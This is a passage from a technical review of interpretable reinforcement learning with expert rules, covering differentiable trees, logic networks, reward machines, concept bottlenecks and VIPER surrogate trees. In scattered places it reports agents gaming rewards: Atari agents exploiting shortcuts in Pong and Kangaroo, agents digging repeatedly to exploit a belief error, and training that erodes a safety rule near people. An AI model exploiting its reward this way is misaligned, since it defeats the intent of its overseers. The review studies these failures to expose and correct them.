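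The size of the difference doesn't reveal whether a rule still holds, though. Doubling $w$ and $c$ and halving $\alpha$ changes every parameter and leaves the rule exactly as it was. A much smaller change can reverse it. Suppose training adds a weight of 0.8 on the speed at which the pole is tipping, so that the pole node becomes

$$D=\sigma\big(\alpha(\text{angle}+0.8\times\text{speed})\big).$$

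If the pole leans right by 0.05 but is swinging back at a velocity of −0.5, the node gives $\sigma(-3.5)=0.03$ at $\alpha=10$, so the policy pushes left 97% of the time. This may well be better control, but an operator who still reads the node as "the pole leans right" would predict the wrong action.

A more useful check is to run the trained policy and count how often each node agrees with its original predicate, and how often the policy takes the recommended action when that predicate is true. The designer can also limit drift in advance, for example by fixing the feature each node uses and letting training move only the threshold, within a range the expert accepts. Using fewer rules may also help. In the full StarCraft game, Silva and Gombolay found that trees with too many parameters often degraded quickly, which they attribute to many small changes adding up.

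### The gap between the soft tree and the readable one

A person cannot yet follow a trained ProLoNet as a tree, because every node may weigh several features and every path contributes to the action. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, describe how to harden it. At each node, they keep only the feature with the largest weight, divide the threshold by that weight, and replace the soft decision with a strict yes or no. At each leaf, they keep only the action with the largest weight. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) uses the same idea.

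Taken literally, the recipe mishandles negative weights. In a node with weights of 0.2 and −3, it would keep the feature weighted 0.2, although the other matters far more. An implementation needs to choose the weight with the largest absolute value and, if that weight is negative, change "greater than" to "less than" when dividing by it.

Even when implemented correctly, hardening can change the policy's behavior. In the pole example, the angle has the larger weight, so hardening discards the speed and restores the expert's rule, "if the pole leans right, push right". But the trained policy pushes left in the case above, so someone who checks only the printed tree can miss that the policy has drifted from the rule.

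The resulting loss of performance varies widely. The table combines results from Silva and colleagues with those from Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*. None of these trees started from expert rules.

| Task | Study | Soft tree | Hardened tree | Hard tree trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | Silva and colleagues | 500 | 499.5 | – |
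| Lunar lander | Silva and colleagues | 97.9 | −88 | – |
| StarCraft minigame | Silva and colleagues | 6.6 | 4.2 | – |
| Cart and pole | Marton and colleagues | 500 | 128 | 500 |
| Lunar lander | Marton and colleagues | −124 | −221 | −57 |
| Pendulum | Marton and colleagues | −310 | −1,343 | −323 |

Silva and colleagues report results for their best agents, while Marton and colleagues average over five training runs, which may explain part of their disagreement about the cart and pole. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) cites the earlier study as showing that hardening need not reduce performance. In that study, hardening did not reduce performance on the cart and pole, but the lunar lander went from a decent score to one typical of frequent crashes.

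The remedy in the last column is SYMPOL, Marton and colleagues' method, which uses a hard tree throughout training. At every step, each node compares a single feature with a single threshold and outputs exactly 0 or 1. The method treats these decisions as soft only when computing the weight changes, as Koul and colleagues did with their three-valued codes. The tree needs no conversion after training, so people can read the same tree that chooses the actions. *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (2026) also trains hard trees directly, but lets each node compare a weighted sum of features, which makes the trees more expressive and harder to read. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) improves a hard tree step by step with standard tree-building methods.

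A hard tree can limit performance. In Marton and colleagues' tests on the lunar lander, an ordinary neural network scored 241, while their SYMPOL tree scored −57. SYMPOL did better on grid worlds, where most questions are naturally yes-or-no. In one grid world, the agent had to avoid lava and reach a goal that was always in the same corner. It succeeded every time, but its tree showed that it had only learned to follow the wall and not step into lava. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as its tree had suggested. After they retrained it with random positions, the new tree included a check for the goal.

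Marton and colleagues learned their SYMPOL trees from reward alone. But a SYMPOL tree is made of features, thresholds and actions, just as an expert's rule is, so it seems natural to start the tree from expert rules. This would close the gap between the soft tree and the readable one. The tree could still drift from the rules during training, but the drift would be visible in the printed tree.

### Logic programs that people can edit: neural DNF-MT

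Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), in *Neural DNF-MT*, use a network that resembles a set of logical rules instead of a tree. DNF stands for disjunctive normal form, a way of writing any yes-or-no rule as an OR of ANDs, such as "(door ahead AND door closed) OR (standing on the goal)". The network has one layer of AND nodes followed by one layer of OR nodes, with one OR node per action. Each node computes

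$$y=\tanh\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i+\beta\Big),\qquad \beta=\delta\Big(\max_i|w_i|-\sum_i|w_i|\Big),$$

where inputs run from −1 (false) to 1 (true). The node behaves like AND when $\delta=1$ and like OR when $\delta=-1$. With two inputs and weights of 6, the AND node has $\beta=6-12=-6$. If both inputs are true, the sum is $12-6=6$, and the output is nearly 1. If only one is true, the sum is $0-6=-6$, and the output is nearly −1. For the OR node, $\beta=6$, so one true input is enough.

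The size of $\delta$ grows from 0.1 to 1 during training, because the network may learn nothing if the logic is strict from the start. The researchers train the policy with an actor-critic method, in which an ordinary neural network, the critic, estimates the value of each state. The critic plays no part in choosing actions after training. Extra penalties push the policy's outputs towards clear true-or-false values.

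To get readable rules, an algorithm removes connections that don't affect behavior, sets the remaining weights to −6, 0 or 6, and then repeats the removal step. The result is an ordinary logic program if the policy always has one clear choice, or a program with probabilities if the policy should randomize. For example, the program extracted for a short corridor where one square reverses the controls was "go left in square 1, otherwise go right".

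In the corridor tasks, the network and its extracted rules reached the goal in the fewest possible steps when the agent could see which square it was in. In blackjack, the network won 42.2% of games when it sampled its actions, the extracted rules won 40.8%, and an ordinary network won 42.8%. On a taxi task, the researchers couldn't find settings that made the new network learn from reward, so they trained it to copy an ordinary network. After rounding, the copies failed to finish from an average of about 3 of the 300 starting positions. In a corridor with three doors, 26 of 32 training runs succeeded, and 25 of those produced logic programs that solved the task in the fewest possible steps.

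The one exception shows how rounding causes errors. The network gave one action a weighted sum of three AND nodes, with weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33. In one state, only the node with a weight of 0.76 was true, so the heavier false nodes outweighed it and the action was off. Rounding set all three weights to 6, so one true node was enough to turn the action on, and the program recommended two actions at once. As with hardened trees, rounding discards how much each condition matters.

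An expert can also edit the extracted program after training. Baugh and colleagues changed the door task so that the agent has to use its "toggle" action on the goal at the end instead of walking onto it. An ordinary network trained on the original task failed at the new one. The researchers edited a few lines of the extracted program and converted it back into a network, which solved the new task without retraining. Converting the logic into a network preserves every true-or-false answer exactly. The inputs are a weaker point because the editors had to work with predicates that the network had invented, such as "a_5", and first had to describe each in terms of what the agent sees. ProLoNets use expert rules as a starting point for further training, but Baugh and colleagues leave doing this with their edited rules to future work.

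### Rules as advice and rules as limits

ProLoNets and neural DNF-MT turn the policy itself into rules. A designer can also keep an ordinary network and let the rules influence it. An early example is *KoGuN* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2020), which uses fuzzy logic, where statements can be partly true. In its driving example, a car is "far to the right" to the degree $0.5x-1$, limited to between 0 and 1, where $x$ is the car's distance from the middle of the road. At $x=3$, the statement is half true.

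A rule's strength is that of its weakest condition, adjusted by trainable weights $\beta$ that start at 1:

$$\text{strength}=\beta_{k+1}\,\min(\beta_1\mu_1,\dots,\beta_k\mu_k),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the degree to which condition $i$ is true. For the cart and pole, the researchers wrote six rules. One pushes right if the pole leans right and is tipping right. If these conditions are true to degrees 0.6 and 0.3, the rule has a strength of 0.3. Training can change how much a condition or rule counts, but it can't swap one feature for another, so these rules keep more of their meaning than a ProLoNet's nodes do.

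A second network, the refine module, corrects the rules' preferences according to the state. The final policy mixes the original and corrected preferences, and the weight on the original ones falls from 0.7 at the start of training to 0.1 at the end. On four tasks, the combination learned faster than PPO alone, even though the rules performed poorly by themselves. It also learned to balance the pole when rewards arrived only every 250 steps, while PPO alone barely learned.

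The rules in KoGuN speed up learning, but they don't make the finished policy readable. Qing and colleagues write that the network only slightly adjusts the output and that the rule weights show how each piece of human knowledge influences decisions. Their description fits the start of training much better than the end. When the rules have a share of 0.1 and the refine module has 0.9, a rule that fully favors one action is overridden if the refine module favors another by more than 0.11 on the same scale.

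*Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (Murari, Veronese and Meli, 2026) tests two versions of such fading advice on grid worlds and a simple game. The first at most doubles the probability of recommended actions before rescaling, so an action with a 25% chance rises to at most 40%. This boost then falls to zero. The second adds a term to the training objective so that good outcomes more easily reinforce recommended actions and bad outcomes more easily discourage the rest. The first version explored better and was the only method to get close to the best score on the largest door-and-key task. The second learned more slowly but ended with the highest returns on the two harder office-delivery tasks. A program had learned the rules from easier versions of the same tasks, so these results may not carry over to an expert's rules.

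The strictest option is a hard limit, often called a shield. It sets the probability of forbidden actions to zero and rescales the rest:

$$\tilde\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)\,\mathbf 1[a\text{ allowed in }s]}{\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)\,\mathbf 1[a'\text{ allowed in }s]}.$$

Training can't weaken this rule, because it isn't stored in the network's weights. If the predicates are correct and at least one action is always allowed, the policy never breaks the rule. But as Murari and colleagues note, the agent can no longer explore all its options and may miss the best policy. A shield also explains only why the agent didn't take certain actions. Its choice among the allowed actions is as hard to interpret as before.

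### Clinical guidelines

Many of the guidelines doctors already use are written as rules. *MedGuideX* (2026) represents each recommendation as a decision tree whose nodes are predicates such as "age ≥ 65" or "eGFR < 30", where eGFR is an estimate of kidney function. For a given patient, the tree yields a recommendation and the path of conditions that led to it. The aim is for a language model to reach the same recommendation by the same path.

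*Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (2026) presents GUIDER, a reinforcement learning method that trains a language model to reason about patient cases, using guidelines, mainly from oncology, as a standard for the intermediate steps. The model has to produce the sequence of decisions from the patient's case, without access to the guideline.

Training the model to copy annotated sequences of decisions made it follow guidelines more closely but lowered its accuracy. Rewarding only correct answers raised accuracy, with a smaller gain in adherence. GUIDER rewards both correct answers and adherence, and it did better than either method on both measures. However, other language models did part of the scoring, and the researchers state that clinicians still need to evaluate GUIDER's safety.

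This is quite different from a policy that adjusts a drip or a ventilator. GUIDER's rules shape the reward and the training examples, so the finished model contains no rule node that anyone can inspect. Its written guideline steps are easy to follow, but the model might have reached its answer in another way. Checking whether it did would require the methods for testing decoded information.

*Beyond Prediction* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning in healthcare, describes a policy with safety constraints on vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The constraints reduced unsafe dose changes by 77.7%, so they evidently didn't work as an absolute ban.

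Several professional guidelines can apply to the same patient and disagree, a problem that may not arise with a single expert's rules. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) translates 12 Chinese guidelines on one class of diabetes drugs into logic with the help of a language model, then uses a solver to check for conflicts. It makes sense to do this before training, because a policy that learns from contradictory rules will resolve the contradiction in whichever way earns more reward, without anyone having chosen that resolution.

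### When the guideline is wrong or incomplete

When an expert's rules miss a situation, the effect depends on the design. A decision tree always reaches some leaf, so it takes that leaf's action and gives no sign that a rule is missing. In KoGuN, no rule fires, and the refine module chooses the action. Gaps are easier to find in KoGuN because a designer can list the states in which every rule's strength is near zero and take them back to the expert.

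Wrong rules do more harm in hard tasks. When Silva and Gombolay randomly flipped rule parameters, the agent did clearly worse in the StarCraft minigame but not on the cart-pole task. Random flips are a mild test, though, because an expert's mistake is likely to be systematic. If a strong rule keeps the agent from ever trying an action, the agent collects no evidence that the action would have been better. Softer rules, or advice that fades as in KoGuN, leave more room for correction. Learning cannot correct a shield, so a wrong limit remains until somebody edits it.

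Training can also remove a correct rule, because it adjusts rules only to increase reward, and experts often have reasons that the reward leaves out. Suppose a robot arm has the rule "move slowly when a person is near", and the reward counts only how many cubes end up in the box. Moving slowly reduces the reward, so training will gradually weaken the rule, and the higher score will look like an improvement. A rule like this belongs in a shield or in the reward. Trainable rules are better suited to advice that the expert would be willing to have overruled.

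## Giving the agent an expert's phases and concepts

An expert who can't explain how to close five fingers around a mug may still know that the task consists of an approach and a grasp, and how to tell when each is finished. Encoding rules as network weights requires the expert to advise on which actions to take. Three other designs only require the expert to provide a vocabulary, and the agent learns how to act through reinforcement learning. The expert names phases for reward machines, facts about the situation for concept bottlenecks, and subtasks for hierarchical policies.

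### A reward machine for the robot arm

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) write the reward function as a finite-state machine in *Reward Machines*, developing an idea they first published in 2018. Somebody has to program the reward function, so there is little reason to hide its structure from the agent. After each step, a labelling function $L(s,a,s')$ returns the set $\sigma$ of predicates that are now true. The machine then moves from its state $u$ to $\delta_u(u,\sigma)$ and outputs the reward $\delta_r(u,\sigma)$. The policy $\pi(a\mid s,u)$ receives both the environment state $s$ and the machine state $u$.

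A machine for the cube task could use six predicates:

- *near*: the gripper is within 2 cm of the cube.
- *held*: the fingers are closed on the cube and it is at least 1 cm above the tray.
- *over box*: the cube is above the box.
- *in box*: the cube rests in the box and the fingers have let go.
- *on tray*: the cube rests on the tray.
- *lost*: the cube has landed out of reach.

The machine stays in its current phase, with no reward, unless one of these conditions holds:

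| Phase | Condition | Next phase | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | near | Grasp | +1 |
| Grasp | held | Transport | +1 |
| Grasp | not near | Reach | −1 |
| Transport | held and over box | Place | +1 |
| Transport | on tray | Reach | −2 |
| Place | in box | Done | +10 |
| Place | on tray | Reach | −3 |
| Any | lost | Failed | −5 |

Here is a run in which the arm drops the cube once:

| Step | What happens | Phase afterwards | Reward |
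|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The arm starts above the tray | Reach | 0 |
| 9 | The gripper comes within 2 cm of the cube | Grasp | +1 |
| 14 | The gripper lifts the cube | Transport | +1 |
| 21 | The cube slips and is falling | Transport | 0 |
| 22 | The cube lands on the tray, 10 cm away | Reach | −2 |
| 27 | The gripper is near the cube again | Grasp | +1 |
| 32 | The gripper lifts the cube | Transport | +1 |
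| 45 | The cube is over the box | Place | +1 |
| 49 | The fingers open and the cube is falling | Place | 0 |
| 50 | The cube lands in the box | Done | +10 |

The total is 13, the same as for a clean delivery. Without the penalty for dropping the cube, the arm could earn 2 points each time it picked the cube up and dropped it, and seven rounds would earn more than a delivery. Discounting makes the later penalty count slightly less than the earlier gains, so a designer might make the penalty larger. Toro Icarte and colleagues also describe an automatic alternative, which gives each machine state a potential $\Phi(u)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(u')-\Phi(u)$ to the reward at every step. This can speed up learning and doesn't change which policies are best.

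The condition for a drop is *on tray* rather than "not held" because a cube falling into the box, as at step 49, is also not held. Using "not held" would have counted every successful release as a drop.

### Reusing experience across phases

Suppose the arm has to deliver a red cube and then a blue one, and it picks up the blue cube first. The machine doesn't advance, so an ordinary learner finds out only that this was the wrong thing to do. But the same movements would have been right in a later phase, and the machine's table gives the reward they would have earned there. From one real step $(s,a,s')$, Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore create a training example for every machine state $\bar u$:

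$$\big(s,\;\bar u,\;a,\;\delta_r(\bar u,\sigma),\;s',\;\delta_u(\bar u,\sigma)\big).$$

By the time the arm has learned to deliver the red cube, it will already have some practice at picking up the blue one. The examples are valid because the machine state affects only the reward, not how the cubes move. They suit methods such as DQN, which can learn from actions the current policy didn't choose, but not PPO. They help less with a single cube, since many combinations, such as the reach phase with the cube already in the gripper, rarely occur.

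### What the phase leaves out

Someone watching the arm can read the phase at any moment. If the fingers are open above a cube, the machine state shows whether the arm is about to grasp it or has just released it. But the phase only records which predicates have come true, so it doesn't show what the network is doing. In the one-cube task, the network can distinguish reach from transport using its observations of the cube, so it may not use the machine state at all. A researcher could test this by feeding the network the wrong phase and seeing whether the arm's behaviour changes.

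Behaviour within a phase stays as hard to read as before, so the machine can't explain why a gripper closed short of the cube.

A designer can make a phase more informative by restricting what the agent may do in it. *Task-Oriented Grasping Using Reinforcement Learning with a Contextual Reward Machine* (Li, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) divides grasping into an approach stage and a grasping stage. The task can end in success, in failure, or with the object out of reach. Each stage has its own rewards, observations and actions. The fingers can't move during the approach, so anyone who sees "approach" knows that the hand won't close yet.

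Trained with PPO, this design succeeded in 95% of 1,000 simulated grasps. A method that rewarded only the transitions between stages reached 84%, and one that rewarded only progress within stages reached 71%. However, the same machine trained with a different learning algorithm, SAC, reached only 61%, so the 95% success rate depends on the learning algorithm as well as the machine.

Language models can now write such machines. In *ARM-FM* (2025), adding the reward from a model-written machine to a sparse reward let an agent solve simulated robot-arm tasks, though a high success rate took careful tuning. Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026), in *RM-VLM*, had a language model write both the predicates and the machine from a description of the task. The machine was equivalent to an expert's in 114 of 120 attempts and malformed in the other six. They trained their policies with the expert's predicates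 and machines, so their success rates don't test the model-written ones. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, learn the machine from records of which predicates a noisy detector reported. The expert then supplies only the predicates, and the learned machines worked about as well as handwritten ones.

### Concept bottleneck policies

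A reward machine adds a phase to the policy's input but doesn't restrict how the network uses the rest of that input. A concept bottleneck policy does. One network, $g$, predicts named concepts from the state, and a second, $f$, chooses the action from those predictions alone:

$$\pi(s)=f(g(s)).$$

For the arm, the concepts might be the positions of the cube and the box, whether the fingers are closed, and whether the cube is held. The usual training objective has two parts,

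$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{RL}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{concept}},$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss and $\mathcal L_{\text{concept}}$ measures how far the predicted concepts are from the expert's labels. If $\lambda$ is too small, training can turn the "concepts" into whatever numbers earn the most reward.

The approach comes from image classification, where Koh and colleagues popularised it in 2020. By 2023, researchers had applied it to teams of reinforcement learning agents.

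Choosing the concepts is difficult because a missing one can make two different situations look identical to $f$. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, let an expert or a language model propose many candidates, and an algorithm then picks a few. It looks for concepts that separate states in which the actions have different values. If $\epsilon$ is the largest difference in any action's value between two states that share the same concepts, the loss in value is at most

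$$\frac{2\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

At $\gamma=0.99$ this is $20{,}000\,\epsilon$, so the guarantee has little practical value. In experiments, however, the algorithm recovered concept sets that people had chosen by hand, and its policies performed as well or better.

### How a bottleneck exposed a shortcut in Pong

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents called SCoBots, which have two bottlenecks. The first lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position and colour. The second uses fixed formulas to compute relations between objects, such as distance and speed. A small network learns to choose actions from these relations, and the researchers then convert it into a decision tree. On nine Atari games, SCoBots scored at least about as well as ordinary deep agents. The researchers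 took the objects from the game's memory, so these scores don't show how well the agents would play if they had to recognise the objects themselves.

In Pong, the tree based its moves on the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the opponent's, and made little use of the ball. This works because the opponent's paddle follows the ball with a short delay, so their vertical positions have a correlation above 0.99.

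The researchers tested this explanation by making the opponent invisible while it went on playing. Both SCoBots and the ordinary deep agents fell to the level of random play. Heat maps of the deep agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible. The test alone is weaker evidence of the shortcut in the deep agents than in SCoBots, because removing the paddle from view also makes the image unlike any the deep agents had seen in training.

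The fix was to remove the opponent from the list of objects and train a new agent, which played well whether or not the opponent was visible. Deleting a named input is much easier than finding and removing a shortcut inside an ordinary network.

The bottleneck also helped in Kangaroo. The player is supposed to climb to a captured joey but can score more by staying on the bottom floor and punching monkeys, which is what unguided agents did. The researchers used the named objects to add a reward for getting closer to the joey, and the agents then completed the level.

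### LICORICE: fewer labels for people to provide

Training both parts of the loss together normally requires concept labels for every state the agent visits, which can mean millions. Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, cut this to a few hundred or a few thousand. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and keep only a random sample of the states, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.
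2. Train several concept networks on the labels collected so far, and request labels for the states on which they disagree most. If three of five networks predict "door open" and two predict "door closed", the disagreement is $1-\tfrac35=0.4$.
3. Continue training $g$ on all the labels.
4. Freeze $g$ and train $f$ by reinforcement learning.

The repetition matters because a better policy reaches new states; for example, an agent that never gets through a door provides no examples of the states behind it.

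The table compares this with joint training, which used unlimited labels and also came close to the maximum reward. The last column gives the results with labels from GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

| Environment | Concepts | Labels, LICORICE | Labels, joint training | Share of maximum reward | With GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, from images | 4 | 500 | 4 million | 100% | under 25% |
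| DoorKey | 12 | 300 | 4 million | 99% | 83% |
| DynamicObstacles | 11 | 300 | 1 million | 99% | 88% |
| Boxing | 8 | 3,000 | 15 million | 100% | under 25% |
| Pong | 7 | 5,000 | 10 million | nearly 100% | under 25% |

Each label covers all the concepts in one state, so 300 labels in DoorKey amount to 3,600 answers. Except for those from GPT-4o, the labels came from the games' code or memory, and people would make more mistakes.

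A high reward doesn't guarantee accurate concepts. In Pong, the agent reached 99% of the maximum reward before its concept error fell below 25%. Many of these errors may be small, because some Pong concepts have hundreds of possible values. Still, anyone who plans to read the concepts at run time should measure their accuracy separately.

A person can also correct a concept while the agent is running. Ye and colleagues corrupted the concept predictions at random, which lowered the reward. They then restored the concepts one at a time, and the reward recovered. In DoorKey, changing only the concept for whether the door was open changed the agent's next action. *Prism* (2026) applies a similar test to an agent that plays Go, overriding the concept assigned to a position and counting how often the move changes.

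### Concept leakage

Suppose the box is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the expert forgot to include its position as a concept. The network $g$ could output 0.91 for "cube held" when the box is on the left and 0.97 when it is on the right. A person correctly reads both as "held", but $f$ can use the difference to steer. This is called leakage, and concept accuracy doesn't reveal it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example from image classification, where a model encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

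*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes leakage about the task from leakage about other concepts. It also counts side channels as leakage, because they carry unnamed information around the bottleneck. Delfosse and colleagues say that one of the earlier multi-agent designs had an optional side channel, which they left out of SCoBots.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures task leakage as

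$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big[I(\hat c_i;Y)-I(c_i;Y)\big],$$

where $c_i$ is the true value of concept $i$, $\hat c_i$ is the prediction, $Y$ is the correct answer, and $I$ is the information, in bits, that one quantity carries about another. If $Y$ is the side the box is on, the true value of "held" carries 0 bits about it. The outputs 0.91 and 0.97 carry 1 bit, so this concept leaks 1 bit.

A model can have a low leakage score even though its concepts don't explain its decisions. One of the four designs in that comparison scored almost zero because it predicts its answer from the image instead of from the concepts. Estimates of leakage also vary with the method, and Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found that the choice of classifier affects how stable the estimates are.

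Simpler tests compare how well the model performs under different conditions. Researchers developed them for image classifiers, but they should carry over to policies:

- **Insert the true concepts.** Replace $g$'s outputs with correct values from the simulator. If the return falls, $f$ may have relied on something other than the named facts. It might also be reacting to a 1 where it normally sees 0.95, so it helps to try rounded outputs as well.
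- **Shuffle the labels.** Retrain the whole policy with concept labels taken from other, randomly chosen states. The labels now carry no information about the scene, so a policy that still performs well must be getting its information some other way. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used both this test and the previous one, and found strong leakage in a model that reads continuous concept values.
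- **Round the outputs.** Let $f$ see only 0 or 1 for each yes-or-no concept. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models built this way from the start. Rounding removes the difference between 0.91 and 0.97, but $g$ can still leak by giving a wrong answer on purpose-like patterns that happen to help $f$.

LICORICE's fourth step reduces one cause of leakage. It keeps $g$ frozen while $f$ learns, so training on the reward can't add extra information to the concepts, but $f$ can still use any that is already there.

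None of these tests would have detected the shortcut in Pong, and finding it required a readable $f$. The true position of the opponent's paddle carries information about the ball, so there was no leakage to detect.

### Named subtasks

In a hierarchical policy, a high-level policy picks a subtask, such as "grasp the cube", and a low-level policy carries it out. Saulières counts 20 such works among the 54 that learn a readable policy directly, but only 12 of them focus on interpretability. The rest are mainly meant to improve performance. In some systems, the subtasks have names or descriptions in ordinary language. In others, a planner chooses the sequence and reinforcement learning fills in each step.

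A reward machine can supply the subtasks. Toro Icarte and colleagues train one low-level policy for each transition, with a bonus for causing that transition and a penalty for causing a different one, so each subtask's name corresponds to a predicate. If an agent has to fetch coffee and mail in either order, the high-level policy can start with whichever is closer. Its choice shows what the agent is going to do next, while the reward machine alone shows only what the agent has already done.

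The drawback is that each low-level policy finishes its own subtask as quickly as possible, regardless of what comes next. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' example, the agent goes to the nearest coffee machine even though another would shorten the whole trip. A robot arm might grab the cube by the nearest edge and then be unable to place it.

### When a detector gets a predicate wrong

The three designs roughly match three questions a person might ask about the arm: which phase it is in, how it has classified the situation, and what it will do next.

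| | Reward machine | Concept bottleneck | Named subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert provides | Phases, predicates, transitions and rewards | Concepts and labelled examples | Subtasks and a test for when each is finished |
| A person can read | How far the task has progressed | The facts behind the current action | What the agent is trying to do next |
| Effect of a wrong detection | The phase may stay wrong for the rest of the episode | The action may be wrong until the detection is right again | A subtask ends too early or never ends |

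Bottlenecks without memory recover fastest. Delfosse and colleagues trained neural versions of SCoBots on inputs where each object was missing 5% of the time and positions had random errors of about 3 pixels. Only the agent playing Kangaroo performed noticeably worse.

Errors in a reward machine can add up. If the detector for *held* gives a false positive on 5% of steps, independently, the chance of at least one during a 20-step grasp is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. After a false positive, the machine above would switch to transport, then return to reach because the cube is still on the tray. Without that return transition, it would be stuck in the wrong phase.

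Tracking a probability for each phase can help, but it can also mislead the agent, as *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows with a robot that digs at a spot it believes has a 30% chance of containing gold. If the robot treats every dig as new evidence, its belief that it has found gold rises to 51% after two digs and to $1-0.7^k$ after $k$ digs. The spot either contains gold or doesn't, so digging there again shouldn't change the belief. Trained agents exploited this error by digging repeatedly in the same place. In another task, agents that used only the detector's best guess often reversed through red lights, because they couldn't see the light while driving backwards.

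Li, Chen and colleagues got the best results from a network trained to predict the machine state from the whole history, but the network needs new training data for each machine. Parac, Ardon and colleagues instead keep a probability for each phase. Their detector is a vision-language model that labels recorded images. They correct the probabilities using the detector's known error rates and using physical constraints, such as the fact that a drawer must be unlocked before it can open. The table gives success rates on simulated robot tasks.

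| Task | Labels taken at face value | Corrected probabilities | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and window | 59% | 98% | 98% |
| Close and lock both | 16% | 53% | 97% |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 84% | 87% | 86% |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 53% | 73% | 72% |

The correction made up for nearly all the detection errors, except in the second task. That task depends on recognising a closed drawer and a closed window, the predicates the model detected least reliably. The method also needs some correctly labelled recordings to estimate the error rates, and it treats repeated observations as independent evidence, so a persistent detection error could produce a wrong result.

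Physical sensors can also miss contact. Li, Zaman and colleagues' real robot succeeded in 83.3% of 60 grasping tasks but only 60% of the pressing tasks, because the hand often touched the object where its glove had no force sensor. Moving the sensors improved pressing but made other tasks worse. Before training, a designer should therefore test each predicate on recordings from every phase in which it can trigger a transition.

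## Restating a trained policy as rules in an expert's vocabulary

Reward machines, concept bottlenecks and named subtasks all require a designer to add the expert's vocabulary before training. If a policy is already trained, a researcher can fit a surrogate model, such as a decision tree, that imitates its actions using features the expert has named. The additive models that Yasui and colleagues fitted to each phase of a running robot were also surrogates, but they only described recorded steps. A surrogate can also control the agent in place of the original policy, which is a much harder test of how well it reproduces that policy.

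### Fitting a tree to a finished policy

The tree doesn't have to use the same inputs as the network. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, took a network that plays the Atari game Pong from images and fitted a tree that tests quantities such as the ball's position and velocity. For the robot arm, an expert might choose the distance from the gripper to the cube, the cube's height, and whether the fingers are closed. The procedure then has five steps:

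1. Run the trained policy and record the features and the chosen action at every time step.
2. Fit a tree that predicts the action from the features.
3. Let the tree control the agent, and record the states it reaches.
4. Feed those states to the original policy, and add its actions to the data as the correct answers.
5. Fit a new tree to all the data and go back to step 3. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best in separate tests.

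This loop comes from DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), a general algorithm for imitation learning. Without steps 3 to 5, the tree would learn only from states that the network visits. Suppose the tree makes a mistake on 1% of steps in those states, and its first mistake moves the arm somewhere the network never goes, such as a pose with the cube wedged under one finger. The data contain nothing similar, so the tree may well make another mistake. If it makes a mistake on every step after the first one, it will average 37 mistakes in a 100-step episode instead of 1. The loop adds these unfamiliar states to the data, labelled with the network's actions. This helps only if those actions are sensible, which isn't guaranteed in states the network rarely met in training.

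### Weighting mistakes by their cost

A small tree can't copy every decision the policy makes, so it matters which mistakes it makes. Suppose an episode has ten steps in which the arm can move the cube down or across. In nine of them the cube is in mid-air, and in one it is at the rim of the box, where moving down would knock it out of the gripper.

| State | Steps | $Q$ of "down" | $Q$ of "across" | Network's choice | Cost of a mistake |
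|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-air | 9 | 9.0 | 8.9 | Down | 0.1 |
| At the rim | 1 | 1.5 | 9.5 | Across | 8.0 |

A tree too small to distinguish the two states has to give the same answer in both. If it is trained to minimise the number of mistakes, it will always answer "down", which is right nine times out of ten but loses 8 points, whereas always answering "across" loses only 0.9 points despite being wrong nine times out of ten.

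Bastani and colleagues' algorithm, VIPER, therefore adds a weight to each state in the DAgger loop:

$$w(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a),$$

where $V$ and $Q$ are the values under the original policy. It draws the tree's training examples in proportion to these weights. In the example, the single rim state has a weight of 8 and the nine mid-air states have a combined weight of 0.9, so the rim makes up about 90% of the new sample and the tree learns "across". The theory behind this is that the surrogate's expected loss of return equals the expected sum of $V(s)-Q(s,a)$ over the states it visits and the actions it takes there.

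In Bastani and colleagues' Pong experiments, VIPER's weighting made the trees much smaller. Reaching the maximum score of 21 took 769 nodes with VIPER and 7,967 with unweighted DAgger. For a score of 20, the figures were 127 and 3,459. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees still don't achieve the best possible tradeoff between size and performance.

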